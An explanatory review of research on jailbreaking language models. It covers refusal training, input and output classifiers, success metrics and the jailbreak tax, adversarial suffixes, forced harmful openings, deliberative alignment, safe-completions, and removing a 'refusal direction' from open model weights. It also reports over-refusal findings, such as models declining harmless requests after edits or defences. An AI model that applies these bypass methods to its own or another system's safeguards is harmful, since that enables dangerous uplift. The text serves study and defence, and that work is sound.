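# Jailbreaks that defeat a model's own refusal training and leave its abilities intact

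## Refusal training, outside filters and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input crafted to make an AI system do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. Developers want them to help a chemist or a network administrator without equally helping someone who is building a weapon or breaking into a power company. So developers train the model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training, and put separate filters around it to block dangerous exchanges.

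A model-level jailbreak defeats the model's own refusals, even if an outside filter would still stop the exchange. It may be useless to an attacker, since some jailbreaks get the model to answer, but badly.

OpenAI and Anthropic define jailbreaks slightly differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's abilities and safety tests, defines them as adversarial prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines them as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, which also covers outside filters. If a prompt gets the model to agree but a filter then blocks it, the prompt is a success under OpenAI's definition and at most a partial success under Anthropic's.

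### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of writing, which includes chemistry, virology and computer security. They adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next piece of text well, and it learns about those subjects in the process. At this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests, so it continues a dangerous question with whatever text would plausibly come next.

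Refusals come from later training. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods by how they teach the model. The simplest method is to teach by example. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the refusal. This works only as far as the model generalises from the examples, and it can generalise too far and refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

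Next, raters look at several answers to one prompt and mark which they prefer. People cannot rate every answer a model will produce, so the developer uses their ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a rater would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A variant replaces the human raters with an AI system.

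Every step of refusal training acts on what the model writes. A refusal earns its full reward whether or not the knowledge behind the declined answer is still in the weights, so nothing in the process rewards forgetting. Siddiqui and colleagues call the result suppression, as opposed to removal, and cite research in which determined elicitation brought suppressed behaviour back. Removal is studied in a separate field called unlearning, where supposedly erased material often leaves traces that can re-emerge. Erasing dangerous virology would also erase knowledge that vaccine developers need. Most deployed models therefore still have the dangerous ability, along with a learned habit of not using it. The 2023 research on jailbreaks examines why that habit fails under some inputs.

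"Refusal" has also come to include partial answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a move away from training models either to help fully or to decline outright. OpenAI had found that approach brittle when a prompt hid the user's intent, and poorly suited to biology and computer security, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous. Its replacement, "safe-completions", rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the same approach, in which the model gives high-level explanations but withholds the step-by-step laboratory detail that a novice would need. A grader can therefore no longer rely on an apology at the start of the reply and has to check whether the answer contains detail that should have been withheld.

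Developers can also change which requests a model refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, so the same model refuses more of their requests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays that in November 2026 OpenAI adjusted the boundaries of two new models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Refusal behaviour can therefore get worse from one version to the next, even when the developer is working on it.

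### The path of one request

A commercial chatbot may use a classifier to check a request before the model answers. The classifier is a separate model, usually smaller, that scores text for harmfulness and blocks it above some threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, both trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic runs such checks on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, instead of simply refusing flagged requests, it routed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user so.

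If the request gets through, it reaches the main model, whose refusal training may or may not make it refuse. If the model starts to answer, the output classifier checks the text as it appears and can cut it off partway.

An output classifier that sees only the answer can miss harmful content, because an attacker can ask for the answer in disguised terms that look innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and answer together. They paid people to attack both designs with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the newer one over 226,000. The newer design's rate per query was roughly half the older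 one's, but two weaknesses are too few to estimate it precisely.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, so the same researchers tried screening all traffic with a cheaper classifier and sending only the suspicious tenth or so to the exchange classifier. They later added probes, very small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity while it writes, instead of reading its text. The finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. That rate matters to the companies because nearly everyone whose request trips a filter is a legitimate user.

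The last stage is review after the conversation ends. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. At OpenAI, a blocked biology response triggers automated review and, where needed, human review. Review cannot take back an answer, but it can let the developer close the attacker's account and keep a copy of the technique.

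An attack can fail because the input classifier catches it, the model refuses, the output classifier interrupts the answer, or the answer is no good. An attack that succeeds once can also stop working after someone reads the logs. The model's refusal is the model-level safeguard because it is part of the model's trained behaviour. The classifiers, later review and account bans are system-level safeguards because a developer can add or remove them without retraining the model. Probes are also system-level safeguards, even though they read the model's internal activations, because switching one off doesn't change what the model writes.

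These failures are hard to tell apart from outside, because a user blocked by a classifier does not learn whether the model would have helped. That is why OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards. It says these tests measure only one layer of its defences. Outsiders who want to do the same need access that ordinary users lack, such as a version with the filters turned off.

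### Did it comply, did it get through, was it any good?

Saying that a model "was jailbroken" can mean that it complied, that its harmful answer got past the filters, or that the answer was of any use. These don't always happen together, and published success rates differ a lot depending on which one the tester counted.

In a hypothetical test, a tester makes 100 attempts with a jailbreak. The model complies in 60, and the output classifier blocks half of those answers. An expert checks the 30 that reach the tester and finds 15 correct.

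| What the tester counts | Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model complied | 60 | 100 attempts | 60% |
| An answer reached the user | 30 | 100 attempts | 30% |
| A correct answer reached the user | 15 | 100 attempts | 15% |
| The filters let a harmful answer through | 30 | 60 answers | 50% |
| A delivered answer was correct | 15 | 30 answers | 50% |

All five figures are accurate, and at least the top three could appear in a paper as the "attack success rate", the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. They fit together by multiplication:

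P(useful answer) = P(complies) × P(passes, given that it complies) × P(correct, given that it passes) = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

The three terms are conditional because they are not independent. An attacker who disguises a request heavily to get it past the filters may leave the model able to interpret only part of it, so raising the middle term can lower the last one.

Real measurements correspond to different rows of the table. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The compliance rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement at the top row, but the figures don't cover the other rows. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter test, in which an answer must get past the classifiers and meet at least half as many points on a grading checklist as the answer of a model with no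 safeguards. Under that rule, a vague or garbled answer counts as a failed attack, but an answer with half the detail still counts as a success.

They also measured quality on its own. They applied two attacks that break a request into pieces and disguise the output to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard but harmless multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The loss in performance that a jailbreak causes in a model is called the jailbreak tax. The share of performance that survives is called capability retention, and simply dividing the scores puts it at about 66% and 44% here. Better formulas allow for lucky guesses. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because if one attack lowers accuracy much less than another,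 somebody can probably find a third that lowers it even less.

The comparison with the unattacked model matters in the invented case too. A score of 15 out of 30 shows damage only if the same model scores higher without the jailbreak. If it also gets 15 without it, the jailbreak hasn't reduced its abilities and the questions are just hard. Testers sometimes get this baseline from a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because the ordinary model would decline the dangerous questions.

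A jailbreak's actual danger also depends on the attacker's persistence and on uplift. If each attempt yields a useful answer 15% of the time and attempts are independent, ten tries will yield at least one with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. OpenAI allows for this in one of its tests, where the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a budget of n attempts. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, however, and a novice who gets a mix of right and wrong answers may be unable to tell them apart. Uplift is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools allow, so even a flawless answer provides none if a search engine would also have given it.

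A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests in a domain with little or no change. Developers fear these most because a serious project involves many questions, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't need to start again for each one.

### What is not a jailbreak

Prompt injection plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The victim is typically the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Usage varies, and OpenAI also applies the term "direct" prompt injection to users' attempts to override a system's higher-ranking instructions. A jailbreak changes only the model's input, while fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on new examples, which can wear away its refusals. Weight editing also changes the model, but it directly alters chosen numbers inside the model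 instead of training on examples.

### Why refusals matter when the filters hold

There is a decent case for not worrying much about model-level jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* work, treat classifier strength as the main factor in how hard a whole system is to break. If they are right, a model that is easy to jailbreak is tolerable behind a good filter, and effort spent on refusals might do more good elsewhere.

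The case depends on the filters being present and working, and skilled people do get past them. Attackers testing the older two-classifier design found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own account. Attackers found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Paid attackers found none against the two-stage version, which uses less compute, but experts outside that programme then broke it with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version held through more than 1,700 hours of attack, which is a strong result but reflects only what one group of people tried.

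Developers also switch filters off on purpose. The defenders who most need a model's knowledge of software flaws ask the questions that a cyber classifier blocks, so Anthropic gives vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It has planned a similar arrangement for biologists. Vetting and stored logs still offer some protection. But if an attacker gets control of a vetted account, no cyber classifier will stop the exchange, and safety depends much more on what the model itself refuses. In the invented case, the attacker would receive all 60 answers and, at the same accuracy, have 30 correct ones instead of 15.

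Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own machine can leave out the developer's filters, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, and can also fine-tune the refusals away. Refusal training is therefore a weak protection for an open model, but it still has some value because fine-tuning takes some skill, data and computing power. A plain-text jailbreak takes almost none of these, and anyone can copy it.

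## The 2023 attacks and why refusal training fails

Jailbreaks first spread in the months after ChatGPT's release, when users shared them on social media and on a website where visitors voted for the best ones. Developers updated their models to block the ones they saw. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why jailbreaks worked. The attacks of that year are now mostly obsolete, but researchers still test new models against the explanations for them.

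### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues call one failure of refusal training competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request that makes refusing look like bad text prediction or bad instruction-following. Suppose a developer trains a model to follow formatting instructions and never to give away the ending of a mystery novel. A user then asks for a summary with exactly one sentence on each of the book's twelve chapters. Refusing breaks the instruction, and a complete summary gives away the ending, so the outcome depends on how strongly each kind of training shaped the model.

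Suppose that all the developer's refusal examples were in English, and a user asks for the ending in Welsh. The model learned Welsh in pretraining, so it understands the question, but it was never trained to refuse in Welsh and may answer. This failure is called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can have abilities that its refusals don't cover.

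To test these ideas, the researchers attacked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 through ordinary chat access. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, so the companies had already had a chance to train against them. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The best single attack raised this to 94% for GPT-4, and a different one raised it to 84% for Claude. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model.

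They then tried the three best attacks on 317 requests they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The researchers read the replies themselves and counted any on-topic answer as a success, so these percentages measure compliance. They remark that the answers often looked informative and accurate, but they didn't grade their quality.

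One attack, which required the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4. When a bland greeting replaced that phrase, the rate fell to 6%. Another attack, which forbade the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25% of the requests but never worked when its rules were reversed. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, as expected if competing objectives were the cause. The evidence is indirect, since outsiders couldn't see how the companies had trained these models.

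The best evidence for mismatched generalisation is a comparison between a stronger and a weaker model. GPT-4 answered 34% of requests disguised with a text encoding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't decode them.

Wei and colleagues concluded that bigger models wouldn't solve the problem by themselves. A bigger model can interpret more kinds of disguised request, so refusal training has more to cover. Scale doesn't resolve competing objectives either, because the conflict comes from what developers reward. For example, the RLHF method used for GPT-4's predecessors penalises a model for drifting too far from its pretrained behaviour while it is learning to refuse. Wei and colleagues also argued that an outside filter will miss disguised requests it can't interpret.

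Training against particular attacks also had limits. Claude v1.3 withstood every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, but other attacks still worked. The model even refused a harmless question asked in a role-play style.

### A suffix that makes agreement more likely

People had to write most of these attacks by hand. In the same month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that a computer could find them. Their attack adds a string of text, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a harmful request. The computer looks for a suffix that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its reply by agreeing. If x is the request, s the suffix and y the agreeing phrase, the quantity to minimise is:

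L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

The probability of the phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If a suffix raises the phrase's probability from 1% to 50%, L falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The formula leaves out the harmful answer because the researchers expected that once a model had started by agreeing, it would go on to answer.

Minimising L directly requires the model's weights, so the researchers used small open models to search for one suffix that would work on 25 requests. They then tested the resulting suffixes on closed commercial models with 388 other requests.

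| Model | Answered the plain request | Answered with at least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, since it counts a request as answered if any of the suffixes worked. No single suffix worked on more than 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. For PaLM 2, whose replies varied from run to run, the researchers also allowed eight tries per suffix. A reply counted as a success if it was a reasonable attempt at the task, so the figures don't measure how much the suffix reduced the quality of the answer.

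An attacker could jailbreak a commercial model without access to its weights by using a suffix found on another developer's model. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models they used, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. That might also explain some of Claude 2's resistance, but they didn't establish why it resisted so much better than Claude 1.

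### How far refusal training reaches into a reply

A few agreeable words at the start of a reply can be enough to defeat refusal training, even though a model could in principle start with "Sure" and then refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that most refusal training changes little beyond the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply.

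The first piece of evidence comes from models with no refusal training. The base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When researchers wrote a short apology and refusal as the start of each reply and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so a developer could make it look safe by training it only to begin one.

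They then measured whether refusal training had taken this shortcut. At each position in a harmful answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of the trained model, P, with those of its base model, Q, using the KL divergence:

D = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and D is zero where training has changed nothing. In both model families tested, D was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

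In the mystery novel example, suppose a reply can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". Replies that begin with "Sorry" never reveal the ending, and replies that begin with "Sure" reveal it 90% of the time. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | P("Sure") | P(reveals ending, given "Sure") | P(reveals ending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| After shallow training | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
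| Shallow training, with a suffix | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Shallow training, "Sure" forced | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Deeper training, "Sure" forced | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Shallow training cuts the chance of a leak from 72% to under 1%, which would look excellent in an ordinary test. But it changes only the probabilities for the first word, where D is about 1.54, and D is zero afterwards. Anything that restores the first word therefore restores the rest of the answer. An attacker can also succeed without a clever prompt by trying repeatedly, because at 0.9% per attempt, 100 independent attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one leak. A real suffix can also change the later probabilities, which the example holds fixed.

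The forced opening in the table is a real attack, because anyone running an open model can write the first words of its reply, and some commercial interfaces have offered the same feature. Qi and colleagues forced the refusal-trained Llama 2 to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases. This rose to 57.0% when they forced the first 40 tokens.

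They also plausibly explain how training ends up this way. People who write example refusals naturally put the refusal at the start, not after half of a dangerous answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. Training therefore almost never teaches it what to do partway through a harmful answer.

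### Training a model to recover

The obvious remedy is to add the missing examples. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the reply started with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. After this training, forced openings succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time, and the success rate of suffix attacks on one test set fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped by about two points. These results strongly support the explanation, because training the model to refuse partway through a reply weakened several different attacks. But a 19% success rate for suffix attacks is still a serious weakness.

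In 2024 Zou, Phan and colleagues trained models so that their internal processing breaks down when they start to produce harmful content (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*). Attacks that force the opening words of a model's reply had worked 84.9% of the time on a refusal-trained Llama 3 and 95.0% of the time on Mistral 7B, another open model. After this training, they worked 3.3% and 4.9% of the time, and scores on standard ability tests barely fell.

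Later research supports the idea that a model has the means to recover. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm in a model's internal state grow clearer as a harmful answer goes on, even though the model keeps writing it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe words 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens, and made forced openings less effective.

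*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current refusal training as shallow. Its model writes an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond, and the safety training affects that whole assessment instead of just the first words of a refusal.

### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI had already built commercial models around a similar idea. A reasoning model writes working text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught such models to consult its safety policy in their chain of thought.

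OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gave the model requests with the relevant policy text and collected its reasoning and answers. Next it trained the model to produce the same reasoning without the policy text in the prompt, so that the model learned what the policy said and how to apply it. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scored the answers. Ordinary RLHF uses a policy only to score answers, and the model has to infer the rules from the scores.

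OpenAI's main example concerns mismatched generalisation. A user disguised an improper request with a cipher and told o1 not to print the decoded text. o1 decoded it in its chain of thought, wrote that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. GPT-4 in 2023 might have answered a disguised request because it looked nothing like the ones it had been trained to refuse, whereas o1 turned the request back into plain English before responding.

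The gains were large on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that the share of safe replies to a set of difficult harmful requests rose from 71.3% for GPT-4o, which did not have this training, to 92% for o1. o1 also answered slightly more of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, 94% against 92.4% for GPT-4o, and did better on four sets of known jailbreaks.

Known jailbreaks are easier to defend against than new ones, though. The automated attacker in *CoP* (2025) succeeded in about 70% of its tests against o1, according to the paper's own grader.

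The same system card describes a more direct response to competing objectives, teaching the model whose instructions take priority. In one test, the system instructions told the model to act as a maths tutor and not reveal the answer to a problem, and the user tried to trick it into revealing the answer. GPT-4o withheld the answer in 33% of cases and o1 in 95%. But o1 did worse than GPT-4o in another test, where the system instructions told the models not to output a certain phrase and an app's developer used a message to try to trick them into it. o1 avoided the phrase in 70% of cases and GPT-4o in 82%.

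### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment did not remove the brittleness that later led OpenAI to adopt safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example about igniting fireworks remotely. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

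With GPT-5, OpenAI kept the reasoning over policy but changed the reward. One score, h, measures how helpful the answer is, and another, s, measures how well it keeps to the safety policy. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

A detailed dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A curt refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1 and get 0.1, while a safe general explanation with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. Helpfulness can no longer compensate for a severe violation, so the two goals conflict less within the reward. Since s depends on what the answer contains, an attacker should also gain less by hiding the purpose of a question.

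Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they received safe-completion training. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses. It was about as safe overall on openly malicious requests, though slightly less safe on those about illegal activity. Human reviewers found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

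GPT-5 also beat o3 by 9 percentage points on the ambiguous requests and 10 on the malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. On biology requests, the share of unsafe answers that a grader rated moderately or highly harmful fell from 42.7% with o3 to 14.7% with GPT-5. An attacker who gets past the training may therefore receive a less harmful answer. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the main tests used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and a determined attacker would keep adjusting the request.

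Others have taken up the approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, steers a model's refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

### What still fits reasoning models

Mismatched generalisation has held up well as an explanation, even though many of the old disguises no longer work on current models. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with deliberative alignment. One known technique succeeded 14.3% of the time alone, and a combination of techniques succeeded 71.4% of the time. They conclude that the model had learned to resist the techniques separately but not together. Wei and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that combinations were the strongest attacks. The percentages are rough, because the test used only 70 prompts and the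 figures match one and five successful categories out of seven. Some of the techniques also exploit the model's training to be helpful, so it is hard to attribute the result to mismatched generalisation alone.

The competing-objectives failure is harder to isolate in a reasoning model, but the trade-off between helping and refusing remains. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested nine published defences on four open reasoning models. Most either improved safety but increased needless refusals, or reduced needless refusals but worsened safety. One defence cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B answered from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 6.0% to 44.6%.

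The claim that safety training is only a few tokens deep needs the most revision for reasoning models, because the first words they write are no longer part of the answer. Ri and colleagues found that these models mostly still decide whether to refuse at the start of their reasoning, rather than later in it. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning could predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. When they kept the first fifth of the reasoning and regenerated the rest, the outcome rarely changed. The reasoning swung from refusal towards compliance or back in only 15% to 34% of cases, depending on the model, and most of those swings had no measurable effect on the answer.

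Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, give the reasoning a larger role. They studied 32 requests per model for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0 and 0.98 out of 1. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually.

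The two results are compatible if most requests are clear enough for the model to decide immediately and reasoning matters mainly for borderline ones. A model can also abandon an early decision. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models whose internal signal for refusal stays strong through most of the reasoning, then drops sharply just before the answer.

A model can still depend heavily on how its output begins, but "a few tokens deep" is too simple a description for a model like gpt-oss-20b. That model is the largest in either the Ri or the Yamaguchi experiments, yet it is far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Outsiders would struggle to repeat those experiments on a commercial model because they require its full chain of thought, and OpenAI showed ChatGPT users only a summary of o1's.

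## Refusal as a direction inside open models

Ri and colleagues could predict a refusal from a model's internal state, so that state must contain a recognisable pattern for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed such a pattern from 13 open chat models. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on most ability tests barely changed. This is the clearest evidence that refusal and knowledge can be separated inside a model. The researchers call their method a jailbreak, although it edits the model rather than the input.

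### A model with two numbers

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer reads and adds to. Real lists have thousands of entries, but suppose one model's lists had only two. The first number records how much the text is about chemistry, and the second how strongly it calls for a refusal. The model refuses whenever the second number is above 2.

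A dangerous chemistry question might produce the state (3, 4), and the model refuses. Setting the second number to zero gives (3, 0), and the model answers with its knowledge of chemistry unchanged. A harmless chemistry question might produce (3, 0.5), so zeroing the second number hardly changes the state. Adding 4 to the second number instead gives (3, 4.5), and the model refuses the harmless question.

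Real models record refusal along a direction, which is a fixed mixture of all the numbers in the list, rather than in a number of its own. Researchers can measure how far a given state extends along that direction. Removing a direction damages whatever overlaps with it but leaves everything at right angles to it untouched. If the invented model recorded chemistry along the diagonal between its two axes, the state (3, 3) would extend 4.2 units along that diagonal. Setting the second number to zero to remove refusal would reduce this to 2.1 units, so half the chemistry would be lost too. Researchers can only find out how much refusal overlaps with knowledge by testing real models.

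### What happened to refusals and test scores

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless requests and selected one direction. They then removed that direction and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a standard refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate grading model rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. Some replies were safe without being refusals. For example, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that it isn't.

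Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This makes the evidence much stronger, because crude damage to a model might also stop it from refusing but would be unlikely to make it refuse on demand.

Removing the direction didn't work equally well on every model. With Meta's default safety instructions in the prompt, the edited Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4% of another set of harmful requests, against 62.9% without them. Edited Qwen models complied at about the same rate either way, even when the researchers gave two of them Llama 2's instructions. The edit apparently left Llama 2 with some way of following written safety rules.

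The researchers also ran standard tests before and after the edit. The table shows two of the largest models and the two whose scores fell by a statistically significant amount on tests other than TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
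| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than 1% on average. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and a good answer corrects the false premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons for the secrecy. The edit may therefore have weakened the model's habit of disputing false premises, which is close to refusal, without removing any factual knowledge.

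Removing refusal doesn't always leave a model's abilities intact. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several ways of removing refusal from models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The effect on school maths scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the method and the model. All these tests use harmless questions, so a school maths score is only indirect evidence about whether an edited model would answer a dangerous technical question correctly.

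### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect and left open what it represents. They found that base models already have similar activations along it when given harmful requests. Refusal training may therefore connect an existing representation of something like danger to refusal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a paper from 2025, reports one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal a few tokens later, just before the reply. The researchers then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence about what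 the refusal direction represents, because "No" can also be a refusal. In a discussion of the work, the researchers accept that the refusal direction may mainly promote refusal phrases.

Refusal involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone is the set of directions made by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts, and every direction in these cones affects refusal. The researchers also found several independent directions, meaning that removing one doesn't change how strongly the others appear. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal better than removing the single direction from the earlier method.

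Their more precise search for a single direction also reduced the damage to TruthfulQA scores by about 40% on average, so some of the loss in the 2024 results came from an imprecise choice of direction.

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is too vague to answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal. Typical pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Despite these differences, adding any of the directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal. With the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of vague or impossible requests.

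The most serious counterexample is gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open reasoning model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing one candidate direction turned only 4% of its refusals into coherent answers. Removing another direction stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent, much as the diagonal case would predict. A different kind of edit might still work, and a result from one model doesn't establish a trend. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares several newer open models with their predecessors and finds that removing refusal has not become uniformly harder.

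### What jailbreak prompts do to these directions

Arditi and colleagues also measured activations in Qwen 1.8B as it processed an adversarial suffix of the kind Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Across 128 harmful requests, the suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length did not. With the adversarial suffix, the components that normally contribute most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The experiment covered only one suffix and one small model, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal direction.

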